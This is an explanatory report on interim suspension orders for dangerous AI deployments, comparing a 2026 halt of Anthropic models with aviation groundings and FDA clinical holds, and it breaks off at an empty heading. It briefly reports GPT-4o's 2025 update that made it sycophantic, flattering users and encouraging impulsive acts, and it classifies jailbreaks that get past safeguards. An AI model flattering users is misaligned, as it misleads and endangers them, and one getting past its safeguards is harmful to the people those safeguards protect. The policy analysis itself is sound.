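# Interim Suspension Orders for Dangerous AI Deployments

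## What an interim suspension order is

An interim suspension order (a "halt" for short) is a binding, temporary order to stop supplying or using a product while an authority investigates a danger or the company fixes it. An authority may have good reason to suspect that a product could seriously hurt people, but the tests and hearings needed to prove it take weeks or months. People may come to harm if the authority waits for proof, but if it acts at once, it relies on evidence that may turn out to be wrong. A halt lets it stop supply immediately and leave the final decision open.

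The term "interim suspension order" is used mostly in licensing law, where the order suspends someone's right to practise or trade. Aviation, drug and competition authorities use similar measures under other names. In AI, the leading case is a US government directive of June 12, 2026. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that, after the directive, the developer Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every user.

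### The five parts of an order

Suppose a product-safety agency learns in one week that three families with the same new model of gas heater have gone to hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning. The agency orders a halt before anyone knows whether the heater, the chimneys or a careless installer is to blame.

Before it may order a halt, the authority must meet a trigger standard, which sets how grave the danger must be and how strong the evidence for it must be. People easily confuse the two when they argue about the standard. In this example, the law requires reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death. Three similar cases in a week are enough for that, though they would not come close to proving a defect in court.

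The order's scope specifies what has to stop and for whom. Here the agency stops both the sale and use of heaters, but only those built since March with a new type of valve.

The lifting condition is what the company must do or prove for the halt to end. For the heater, the company must fit a different valve, and an independent laboratory must run fifty repaired heaters for 200 hours without finding dangerous levels of gas. Both sides then know from the first day what would end the halt. "Until the heater is safe" would be a poor lifting condition, because the company would have to guess what the agency wanted and the agency could keep changing its mind.

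The halt also has a time limit, in this case 60 days, after which it lapses unless the agency renews it with fresh reasons. This prevents a halt from continuing only because the agency has stopped paying attention. The maker can put its case to a tribunal within ten days, and the tribunal can end the halt early if the agency was wrong to impose it.

The term "interim suspension order" appears in British law on doctors. Section 41A of the Medical Act, in the text of *Part V Professional Conduct and Fitness to Practise* (2001), allowed a committee of the General Medical Council to suspend a doctor's registration if satisfied that this was necessary to protect the public, or was otherwise in the public interest or the doctor's own. Before making the order, the committee had to let the doctor appear, with a lawyer. A suspension could last up to 18 months. The committee had to review it within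 six months and then at least every three months, and could review it sooner if new evidence emerged. A court could end the suspension, or extend it by up to 12 months at a time.

Under section 41A, the committee could replace a suspension with conditions on the doctor's practice if those would protect the public well enough, but it did not have to set a lifting condition, which states what would end the suspension. The natural end was the verdict in the main case. That makes some sense for an accused person, who may have nothing to repair, but a product usually does, so a lifting condition matters much more when an authority halts a product.

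Companies can also receive these orders. In November 2025 the California Department of Cannabis Control (2025) obtained one against a licensed cannabis distributor, based on findings that the company had broken the law and that letting it continue operating would endanger public health, safety and welfare. Because the order requires a violation, regulators cannot use it against companies that have followed the rules. That requirement would be awkward to copy for AI, because a model might prove dangerous even if its developer had broken no rule.

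Californian procedure also allows for emergencies. Under an earlier version of the statute on Justia, a free online law library, the licence holder gets at least 15 days' notice of the hearing. If serious injury to the public would occur before then, the order can take effect without notice, and the licence holder is entitled to a hearing within the next 20 days.

### Measures that resemble a halt

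Several other measures also keep a product away from its users, and arguments about AI often run them together.

An authority imposes a permanent ban after it has finished its inquiry and decided that the product should not be on the market. The ban has no condition for being lifted, so the company can return only by winning an appeal or offering a different product. A suspension that drags on can become a ban in practice without anyone having decided to impose one.

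A recall covers units that people already own, which the maker must collect, repair or refund, while a halt may stop only further sales. The two are nearly the same for software that runs on a company's own servers, because switching off the service ends both new supply and existing use. This is presumably why Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), objected to "recalling a commercial model" even though nobody had a physical product to send back.

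Where the law requires approval before release, delay keeps a product off the market, whereas a halt applies to a product already in use, so delay leaves it there. The United States took a small step towards early review of AI with an executive order of June 2026, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess new models before a wider release, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Companies share the models voluntarily, so this is still some way from an approval requirement.

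A court injunction can have the same effect as a halt ordered by an agency, but a judge grants it after someone has argued for it in court. An agency with its own power to halt acts first, and the company goes to court afterwards if it objects.

A company can also roll back its own software, replacing the current version with an earlier one. On a Friday in April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

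No regulator is likely to match that pace. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) recommended that developers settle in advance what would trigger a correction and who would decide on it, and listed tools short of a full shutdown, such as filtering a model's answers or limiting how often people can use it. A company can also decide not to release a model at all, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But all of these measures depend on the company agreeing that there is a problem. A power to order a halt exists for cases where the company does not agree, as Anthropic did not in June 2026.

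### What there is to halt in an AI model

The models at issue are mostly frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A frontier model one year may be ordinary the next, so an order or law that uses the term needs a way to specify which models it currently covers.

How far a halt can reach depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers controlled by its developer or a partner, who can cut off people using it through an app or sending it requests from their own programs. An open-weight model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its answers, can be downloaded and run by anyone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases irreversible. Platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but people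 who have already downloaded it can keep it and pass it on. The host of a closed model can fix every copy at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make users install an update.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. If that estimate holds, halting a hosted model can allow time for a repair, or for potential victims to strengthen their defences, but it probably cannot keep a capability out of circulation for long.

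A layer of safeguards usually sits between the model and its users, and a repair is most likely to happen there. One of these safeguards is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A blocked user may still get an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes passing blocked requests to a less capable model, which cannot give a malicious user as much help.

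A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests that were very unlikely to be harmful anyway, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. It has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, a temporary order that could be lifted only when there were no more jailbreaks would become a ban. A workable condition for lifting the order therefore has to name a particular technique, or a level of severity above which a jailbreak counts.

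Rollback, the other obvious repair, is also limited because it requires an earlier version to go back to. OpenAI had one in April 2025. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days when the US government acted, and its users could only turn to other, weaker models.

### Two ways to be wrong

An authority that decides before the facts are established can halt a safe product or leave a dangerous one in use. Bengio and colleagues call this problem in AI policy generally the "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

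The experience of British nurses suggests some caution about relying on a halt's temporary nature to make a mistaken one tolerable. Under the current rules in *Interim orders*, guidance from the Nursing and Midwifery Council, which regulates the profession, an interim order can last 18 months, with a review every six, and a court can then extend it by up to 12 months at a time. A suspended nurse loses that time even if the regulator eventually clears them. RCNi's *Nurses stuck in the NMC system* reports that a judge has questioned how the regulator uses its suspensions, which can last many months and damage nurses' careers.

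When an authority halts a safe product, the company and its customers know the same day and complain. When it leaves a dangerous one in use, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone is hurt and somebody traces the injury to the product. That might make an authority too reluctant to act, although it also faces the opposite pressure, since after a disaster people ask why the regulator ignored the warnings. If an authority orders a halt and nothing bad happens, it is often impossible to tell whether the halt prevented harm or none would have occurred anyway.

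Changing the trigger standard mostly trades one error, halting a safe product, for the other, failing to halt a dangerous one, and the right balance depends on how much harm each error does. Only better and earlier evidence reduces both. Anthropic sets its safety classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it widened this "safety margin" for Fable 5 so that fewer dangerous requests would get through, which meant blocking more innocent ones. The new classifier that the company trained during the June halt blocks the jailbreak technique at issue in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more ordinary coding and debugging work. At the other extreme is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a loss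 of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A threshold of 10 deaths would rarely catch a safe product, but it is met only after the harm that a halt is meant to prevent has happened.

Authorities in aviation, drug safety and competition law have long made such decisions, and in all three fields they have learned to tie a halt to a specific problem that the company must fix. That is easiest when the product doesn't otherwise change. A grounded aircraft changes only when mechanics work on it, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year, and altered its behaviour overnight when it had to. It can also be unclear what counts as the product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one underlying model with different safeguards, so an order has to specify whether it covers the weights, the product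 or only a certain behaviour. A halt could also affect many people, since Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million using leading AI systems every week. Whether a halt tied to a specific fix can work for a product that changes so often and has so many users is an open question.

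## Aviation: grounding aircraft until a fault is fixed

Aviation authorities can ground every aircraft of a type within hours. They usually do so with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition, if necessary before the next flight. The directive identifies the affected aircraft, the danger and the work required before each one can fly again. If a repair is already known, most of the fleet can be flying again after a weekend. Otherwise, the authority can only keep the aircraft grounded until someone finds a fix, which took six months for one cargo jet and twenty for the Boeing 737 MAX.

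The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these directives in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them in the EU. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, recommends changes and reviews emergency orders against the certificates of pilots and airlines, but it cannot ground an aircraft type.

### From fault report to return to service

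A fairly minor incident can lead to a grounding. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched nose-down without any command from its pilots. The jolt slightly injured 22 of the 124 people aboard, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a website that republishes the board's records. US airlines must report such failures to the FAA. In its report, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* (2025) reproduces, JetBlue traced the fault to an elevator aileron computer, one of the units that turn pilot or autopilot commands into movements of the control surfaces. Mechanics replaced it, found no further faults and cleared the system for service.

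That dealt with one aircraft. To issue a directive, the FAA has to find an unsafe condition that probably exists, or will develop, in other aircraft of the same design. It does not have to prove the cause. When the agency issued *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the published version of its A320 order, Airbus had identified the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. But an uncommanded movement of the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, could overstress the structure and cause a crash.

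The FAA normally proposes a directive and takes public comments before making it binding. US law lets an agency skip that step for "good cause", and the FAA did so here because of the risk to passengers. It sent the order straight to owners and operators on November 28, and the order bound each of them on receipt. The FAA published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on January 5, 2026, and invited comments until February 19. Most airlines had done the work long before then.

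An airline could not carry passengers on an affected A320 until a mechanic had replaced or modified the computer. It could fly the aircraft to a workshop without passengers, in up to three flights. An airline with a different way of removing the danger can ask the FAA to approve it as an "alternative method of compliance", and a named official decides on the request.

Regulators can also add to the list of accepted repairs. At first, EASA accepted only the previous version of the computer. After a two-week public consultation in April 2026, it replaced its order with the *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), which also allows later versions that Airbus has approved and that do not have the fault. Airlines that had rolled back their software could then upgrade to one of those versions.

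Each aircraft returns to service when a mechanic has done the work such a directive requires. Nobody has to lift the directive for the whole fleet, and it stays in force so that no one refits the faulty part.

### Boeing 737 MAX: two crashes and no repair ready

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive warning that a faulty sensor reading could force the aircraft into a dive, according to Business Jet Traveler. The sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, fed MCAS, software that Boeing had added because the aircraft's larger, heavier engines changed how it behaved near a stall. The directive revised the flight manual to tell pilots how to respond but left MCAS unchanged. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737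 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the EU followed on March 12. The FAA did not ground it at first. In its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), dated March 11, the FAA told foreign regulators that it had sent staff to support the Ethiopian investigation. By the time it grounded the aircraft on March 13, dozens of countries had acted, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

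The FAA explained why it changed its mind in its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). New information from the wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off, together with newly refined satellite data on its flight path, pointed to similarities with the Lion Air crash. The FAA concluded only that the two accidents might share a cause. Boeing recommended a suspension the same day, while expressing full confidence in the aircraft.

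The FAA asked for evidence linking the crashes before it grounded the 737 MAX, while the other regulators acted because a new aircraft type had crashed twice in under five months. No 737 MAX crashed in the three days between the second crash and the FAA's order, but nobody could have known that in advance, and the delay saved airlines very little.

The FAA issued the March 13 order under its power to act immediately in an emergency, not as an airworthiness directive. The order was to last until the agency's head decided that the emergency no longer required it, a condition hardly more specific than "until the heater is safe". The order allowed flights without passengers for testing and repairs, and experimental certificates for work on design changes, so Boeing could develop a repair while its customers' aircraft were grounded.

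The FAA did not turn this into a list of specific conditions until November 2020. Under a new airworthiness directive, airlines had to install flight control software that compares both angle sensors, where the old version had relied on one. The new MCAS can push the nose down only once each time the sensors detect a dangerous angle, and never so hard that the pilots cannot counter it. Airlines also had to install new display software, reroute wiring that controls the tail's trim, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots also needed new training, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). Engineers found the wiring problem, which had played no part in the crashes, while re-examining the aircraft. They might have missed it during a shorter halt with a narrower condition.

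The directive replaced the emergency order for US aircraft already built, and the FAA rescinded the order. After 20 months of not knowing what would satisfy the regulator, airlines had a list of requirements to meet for each aircraft.

### Boeing 737-9: a quick inspection and a slow factory

The 2020 conditions dealt with the aircraft's design. On January 5, 2024, a different kind of fault appeared in the 737-9, a longer version of the 737 MAX. A door plug, the panel that fills an unneeded exit opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The FAA grounded about 171 aircraft the next day and approved an inspection of the plugs and their bolts and fittings on January 24. Airlines resumed passenger flights with the aircraft within days.

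NTSB investigators traced the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Workers had opened the plug so others could repair rivets beside it, then closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing could not produce a record of the job.

Inspecting existing aircraft can find missing bolts, but it doesn't prevent defects in new ones. So when the FAA approved the inspection, it also barred Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production, and it held the rate at 38 a month until October 2025. The cap applied to Boeing and didn't keep the grounded aircraft from flying. It lasted about 21 months, while the grounding lasted less than three weeks.

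After 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft and issued them itself, yet an aircraft without its door plug bolts still reached Alaska Airlines. Checks on a finished aircraft can easily miss unfinished work behind a wall panel.

The FAA has since used a more informative test. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, according to the FAA (2026). Over eight months, quality findings were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates, and in July 2026 the FAA returned the task to Boeing. That is evidence that Boeing's inspectors had become about as strict as the government's, but it is weaker evidence of how well the factory builds aircraft, because the government's inspectors had missed the bolts.

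### Airbus A320: a rollback over one weekend

The order that followed the JetBlue incident is the closest match in aviation to rolling back an AI model. A software update had introduced the weakness, according to EASA (2026), and for most aircraft the fix was to reinstall the previous version.

The JetBlue aircraft pitched down at 17:48 UTC on October 30. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* (2025), a notice from the French accident investigators, it did so for four or five seconds and lost about 100 feet. The rest of the fleet kept flying as usual for the next four weeks. Investigators sent the flight recorders to Washington and the computers to Thales, a French electronics company, which examined them with NTSB staff present. A possible link to the software emerged only in the last week of November, according to Oman Observer's *Airbus narrows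 software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025). After talks with regulators, Airbus sent airlines an eight-page alert on Friday, November 28.

The alert reached Flyadeal, a Saudi airline, at about 9 p.m. in Jeddah (18:00 UTC), and its chief executive was back at work by 9:30. EASA and the FAA made the repair compulsory the same day. EASA's order took effect about 30 hours after the alert, at 23:59 UTC on Saturday, according to the header posted on an aviation forum in *EASA Emergency Airworthiness Directive A320* (Homo Aeroportus, 2025).

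By Saturday morning the Hungarian airline Wizz Air had finished and India's IndiGo had nearly finished, with about 200 affected aircraft and no cancellations, according to ch-aviation (2025). The timing helped them. KSL's *Global airlines race to fix jets as Airbus apologizes following A320 recall* reported that the alert came as European and Asian airlines were parking their short-haul jets for the night, but arrived during the day in the United States, on the busy Thanksgiving weekend. American Airlines expected to finish nearly all its aircraft on Saturday. JetBlue was still working late on Sunday and expected to have 137 of its 150 affected aircraft back by Monday and to cancel about 20 flights. Avianca, in Colombia, had stopped selling tickets for travel until December 8. On Monday, December 1, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft that Airbus had thought might need work were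 still awaiting repair (Airbus, 2025).

The job was simple. A mechanic carried a device called a data loader into the cockpit, plugged it in and installed the earlier version. Airbus does not send the software remotely, to protect against cyberattacks. The company first allowed three hours for each aircraft. The FAA estimated labour at $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 for the roughly 550 US aircraft that might need it, not counting parts. Some older aircraft needed a new computer, which took longer.

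Airlines spent much of the first day finding out which aircraft to repair. The alert did not list serial numbers, and Airbus did not have a full, up-to-date record of which software each aircraft carried. American Airlines first thought it had 340 affected aircraft and later cut the figure to 209. At least one large airline also ran short of data loaders. A company that hosts its own AI model has neither problem, which helps explain how OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day.

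Regulators acted before anyone had settled the cause. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computer. SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the sun, noted that no burst of high-energy solar particles was under way in late October and most specialists suspected a cosmic ray from elsewhere. In its published account, the NTSB still lists the software as a possible contributing factor. The type of particle hardly mattered for the repair, because the earlier version of the software did not have the weakness.

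Regulators can also act on weak evidence more easily when the remedy is cheap. If Airbus had been wrong about the software, airlines would have lost a weekend and a few hundred dollars of labour per aircraft, plus the cost of disrupted flights. Regulators might have wanted firmer evidence if the only option had been to ground 6,000 aircraft for months.

### MD-11: a grounding with the repair left blank

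Three weeks before the Airbus alert, the FAA issued an order of this open-ended kind for a much smaller fleet. On November 4, 2025, the left engine and its pylon, the structure that attaches it to the wing, tore off a UPS McDonnell Douglas MD-11 cargo aircraft during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

Four days later the FAA prohibited flights by all MD-11s until operators had inspected and repaired them using a method approved by one of its managers, but no such method existed yet. On November 14 the agency extended the order to the older DC-10 and MD-10 because their engine mounts are similar. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2025) covers 167 US aircraft and describes the order as an interim action. Flights to a workshop also needed special approval.

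Investigators found fatigue cracks in the engine mount and traced the problem to a bearing inside it. In 2011 Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, sent airlines a letter about four earlier failures of the bearing on three aircraft, according to FreightWaves' *Part that broke in UPS cargo jet crash had history of failure*. Boeing judged that such a failure would not endanger a flight, FlightGlobal reported. It recommended an improved bearing for replacements but did not prohibit the old design, according to the NTSB. Unlike a directive, such a letter does not bind airlines. Documents at the NTSB's May 2026 hearing showed that a mechanic at the company that maintained UPS's MD-11s had never heard of the warning, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

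Boeing had also persuaded the FAA to lengthen the interval between required inspections from 19,900 flights to 29,260, although it already had reports of seven flawed bearings, according to the Associated Press report *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (Funk, 2026). Three more flawed bearings were found before the crash. The UPS aircraft had made 21,043 flights, so it would have been due for a thorough inspection under the old schedule. Boeing and FAA officials admitted at the hearing that they had misunderstood the risk.

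The grounding lasted six months, until the FAA approved Boeing's procedure in May 2026. Airlines must replace the bearing before an aircraft flies again and then after every 4,000 flights. According to Kulisch, in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*, FedEx resumed commercial flights that month and planned to bring back its 29 aircraft gradually as they went through maintenance and their pilots took refresher training. It intends to keep flying them until 2032. UPS retired its MD-11s. Shortly before the FAA's approval, the Kentucky congressman Morgan McGarvey had asked the agency to ground the type permanently, citing its structural weaknesses and declining use. The NTSB has not yet said what caused the crash, and Funk reported that its final report might not appear until early 2027.

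### What a short grounding depends on

The FAA grounded the aircraft quickly in all four cases, within four days of the latest accident or, for the A320, within a few hours of the manufacturer's alert. The groundings lasted from a weekend to 20 months, depending on how much engineering remained. Airbus already had an approved earlier software version for the A320, and door plug inspections meant comparing the plug with its design. For the 737 MAX and the MD-11, engineers first had to work out what would make the aircraft safe.

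The shortest groundings also had a fault that a mechanic could recognise. EASA's A320 order identifies the faulty computer by two part numbers, so an airline could check the unit to see whether the order applied. It could also tell when the halt was over for an aircraft by checking whether it had an accepted version of the computer.

Authorities also know who operates each airliner, because every one is on a national register with a named operator. This let the FAA send an emergency order to every US owner it knew of in a day. Regulators also rely on one another's findings. EASA oversees Airbus's designs, and the FAA adopted EASA's A320 order almost unchanged instead of starting its own inquiry. The 737 MAX strained that trust, because in March 2019 the rest of the world grounded the aircraft before the FAA, the authority responsible for overseeing its design, did.

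Compulsory reporting reveals faults before they kill anyone, as it did with the A320, but someone still has to judge them correctly. Boeing received the MD-11 reports years before the crash and misclassified them. Independent investigators matter most at this stage. Because the NTSB neither certifies nor sells aircraft, it can question the regulator as freely as the manufacturer, as it did at the Louisville hearing. If the regulator had investigated alone, it would have had to expose its own decision to relax the inspections.

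## Drug safety: clinical holds, suspended licences and conditional return

Nobody can repair a drug the way a mechanic replaces a faulty part in an aircraft. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in a thousand, the company can only change who takes it, at what dose and with what tests during treatment. Drug regulators therefore often halt a product because they lack information about it, and they let many drugs return under restrictions.

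In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs both in trials and on sale. It can stop a trial with a phone call. Immediately stopping sales of an approved drug is much harder, and the government has hardly ever used its emergency power to do so.

### Clinical holds

A company that wants to test a new drug in people must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application, which describes the drug, the animal tests and the planned trials. The company may start 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay a planned trial or suspend a running one. If a running trial is put on hold, the company may not recruit new patients and must take existing patients off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

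Section 312.42 of the Code of Federal Regulations' drug rules, *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), lists the grounds for a hold. The FDA can stop a Phase 1 trial, the first and smallest kind, if it exposes people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". It can also do so if the investigators are unqualified, if the brochure that tells them about the drug is misleading, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risks. It can stop a Phase 2 or 3 trial on any of these grounds, and also if the trial's design clearly cannot meet its stated aims.

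The missing-information ground makes the trigger standard much easier to meet, because the FDA only has to show that the company has not supplied enough information to tell whether a drug is dangerous. The examples in FDA's *IND Application Procedures* include a drug whose impurities the company has not described well enough to judge their effect on health, and a plan to give every volunteer a drug on the same day when it might cause a sudden reaction. The company can also work out roughly what to do next from either objection.

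Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the company before ordering a hold. The director of the division that reviews the drug makes the decision and can give the order by telephone, with a brief reason, but must explain it in writing within 30 days. *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for staff at the FDA's drug centre, requires them to list in the letter the steps the company must take, and to label any other criticisms "nonhold issues" so that the company knows what it must address before the trial can resume. A full hold stops every trial under the application, while a partial hold stops only some of them, or part of one.

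Congress also requires the FDA to reply in writing within 30 days once a company has asked it to lift the hold and has responded to every issue, according to the Federal Register (1998). If a company sends its response on March 1 but skips an issue, FDA staff should say so by March 15, and the 30 days do not start. Otherwise, the company should have a decision, with reasons, by March 31. A response is complete if it addresses every issue, even if it does not resolve them all, so staff cannot postpone a decision by calling a weak answer incomplete. A missed FDA deadline does not allow the company to restart the trial.

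A hold has no expiry date. After a year the FDA can make the application inactive, and after five more years it can terminate the application. A company that disagrees takes its case to the officials who imposed the hold, then to their managers, and can suggest that the FDA consult outside experts. None of these is an independent tribunal. In November 2019 the biotechnology company Regenxbio sued, arguing that the FDA had held two of its programmes without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the holds in January 2020.

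The FDA has a stronger power, with a higher threshold, for the most serious cases. Under the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, it must terminate the application at once if continuing a trial presents "an immediate and substantial danger". The company can then ask for a hearing on whether to reinstate the application.

### How often holds happen and how long they last

The FDA's drug centre imposed 380 clinical holds in fiscal 2022, 259 full and 121 partial, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). That was up from 198 in 2012. The centre for biologics, which covers vaccines, gene therapies and other products made from living material, imposed 115 in calendar 2022.

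Most new applications still go ahead. In fiscal 2013 the drug centre received 1,410 and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within the first 30 days. According to RAPS's *Convergence* (2024), a conference report from a professional body for regulatory staff, the share held at the biologics centre fell from 26% in fiscal 2021 to 8.4% in the first three quarters of fiscal 2024. Christopher Joneckis, an official at the centre, credited earlier meetings with companies and better training of reviewers. The figures fit that explanation, but more lenient reviewing could have produced the same fall.

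More than half of the applications held in 2013 became active within a year. Companies announced 33 holds on cell and gene therapies between 2020 and 2022, and the FDA lifted about 80% of them, after 6.2 months on average. That average excludes unresolved holds, so it understates the typical wait. Since the FDA has only 30 days to answer a complete response, companies probably spend most of a hold gathering data or redesigning the trial. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that some trials go through three, four or five rounds of questions and never come off hold.

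Outsiders cannot easily check individual holds. The FDA treats the existence of an application as confidential and does not routinely comment on holds, so the public usually hears only the company's account.

### Imminent hazard: suspending an approved drug

Once the FDA has approved a drug, it must normally offer the company a hearing before withdrawing approval. But if the secretary of health finds "an imminent hazard to the public health", federal law allows the secretary to suspend approval immediately and give the company a fast hearing afterwards. The secretary cannot legally delegate this decision, so the FDA can recommend a suspension but not order one.

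The secretary first used the power in 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug. In some patients it caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those affected. An FDA advisory committee voted unanimously in October 1976 to remove the drug from the market. The following April the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, asked the secretary to suspend it. FDA staff estimated that phenformin would kill between 4 and 60 patients a month and that an ordinary withdrawal could take another six to twelve months.

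The secretary suspended approval on July 25, 1977, but gave the companies 90 days to end general sales so that patients could change treatment. The order also let a small number of patients keep getting the drug if its benefits to them outweighed the risk. Seven doctors and six patients sued to block the suspension, but District Judge Corcoran denied their request in *Memorandum and Order*.

The secretary had considered five things: how serious the harm would be while the ordinary withdrawal procedure ran, how likely it was, what patients would risk by losing the drug suddenly, whether the ordinary procedure would probably end in withdrawal anyway, and whether another measure would protect the public. The doctors and patients argued that "imminent" meant a crisis, and that data this old could not show one. Corcoran disagreed, saying it was enough that serious harm was likely during the time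 the ordinary procedure would realistically take. On that reading, a slow ordinary procedure makes an emergency order easier to justify.

Even in this emergency, about a year passed between the committee's vote and the end of general sales. If the staff's estimate was right, between 48 and 720 patients died from the drug in that time.

Suspensions of approved products have been rare, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *Vaccine Suspension* (2025). The phenformin case may be one reason, because it set a high bar for later requests. In the 1980s the health secretary Margaret Heckler considered suspending phenylbutazone, an anti-inflammatory drug that could cause fatal blood disorders. According to Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone-Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*, she declined after finding its death rate lower than phenformin's, which officials had put at 60 to 1,000 per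 million users.

A cabinet member must also personally decide to use the power, and most companies stop selling a drug before that happens. Those that resist can delay withdrawal for a long time. The maker of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, contested its withdrawal for two and a half years, more than four times as long as the FDA had taken to approve it, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*. The imminent-hazard power would not have helped, because the complaint was that Makena didn't work. Congress has since created a faster procedure for drugs that the FDA approved on early evidence.

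### The EU's urgent procedure

In the European Union, a national regulator that is considering whether to suspend a drug or ban its supply must tell the other member states, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Commission. Under Article 107i of the EU's medicines directive, this starts an urgent EU-wide review. A regulator that cannot wait may suspend the drug in its own country in the meantime.

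The EMA then announces the review publicly and names the drugs concerned. Article 107j gives the companies, health professionals and the public a right to submit information. The agency's safety committee has 60 days to recommend an outcome, which can be anything from no action to revoking the licence.

Suspending a drug's licence in the EU takes longer than imposing a clinical hold, but the decision normally comes with written conditions for lifting the suspension. A common condition is that the company must identify a group of patients for whom the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. In the US, an imminent-hazard suspension leads to a hearing on whether to withdraw approval, and the statute does not require the secretary to say what evidence would allow the drug back on the market.

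### Tysabri: back on the market with a register

The FDA approved Tysabri (natalizumab), a drug for multiple sclerosis, in November 2004. Three months later its maker, Biogen Idec, withdrew it, and the FDA put the drug's trials on hold. According to The Medical Letter, three of about 3,000 trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare viral infection of the brain. Two of them died (Peck, 2006).

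The agency let the trials resume a year later, after confirming that there were no more cases. It then asked its advisers whether the drug could return to the market, and they recommended mandatory patient registration with regular follow-up. On June 5, 2006, 16 months after the withdrawal, FDA's *Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* (2006) announced the drug's return. Doctors were to prescribe it only to patients whom other treatments had not helped or had harmed, and not together with other drugs that act on the immune system, because the FDA did not know how such combinations affected the risk.

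Every patient and prescriber had to enrol in a programme called TOUCH. According to a presentation by Katz, an FDA official, it let the agency track both the number of PML cases and the number of people taking the drug. Regulators often lack the second number. If doctors report that a drug has harmed ten patients, regulators cannot tell whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million unless they know how many people took it.

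The restrictions did not remove the danger. The first two new cases were in patients who had not recently taken any of the other immune drugs, according to an FDA notice to prescribers. But the register and a separate worldwide study let the company estimate the risk from far more people than the trials had included. Practical Neurology reported that, with about 52,000 patients treated, a Biogen Idec executive put the risk at about 1.2 in 10,000, compared with the earlier estimate of 1 in 1,000. The company had an interest in a low figure. The risk also later turned out to rise with the length of treatment, so an average that included many recent starters understated the risk for long-term users.

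Registers and restrictions also depend on doctors following the rules. Many hospitals ignored the EU's limits on hydroxyethyl starch, an infusion the EU later suspended. US auditors have questioned how well the FDA can tell whether its programmes work.

### Elevidys: a halt by request

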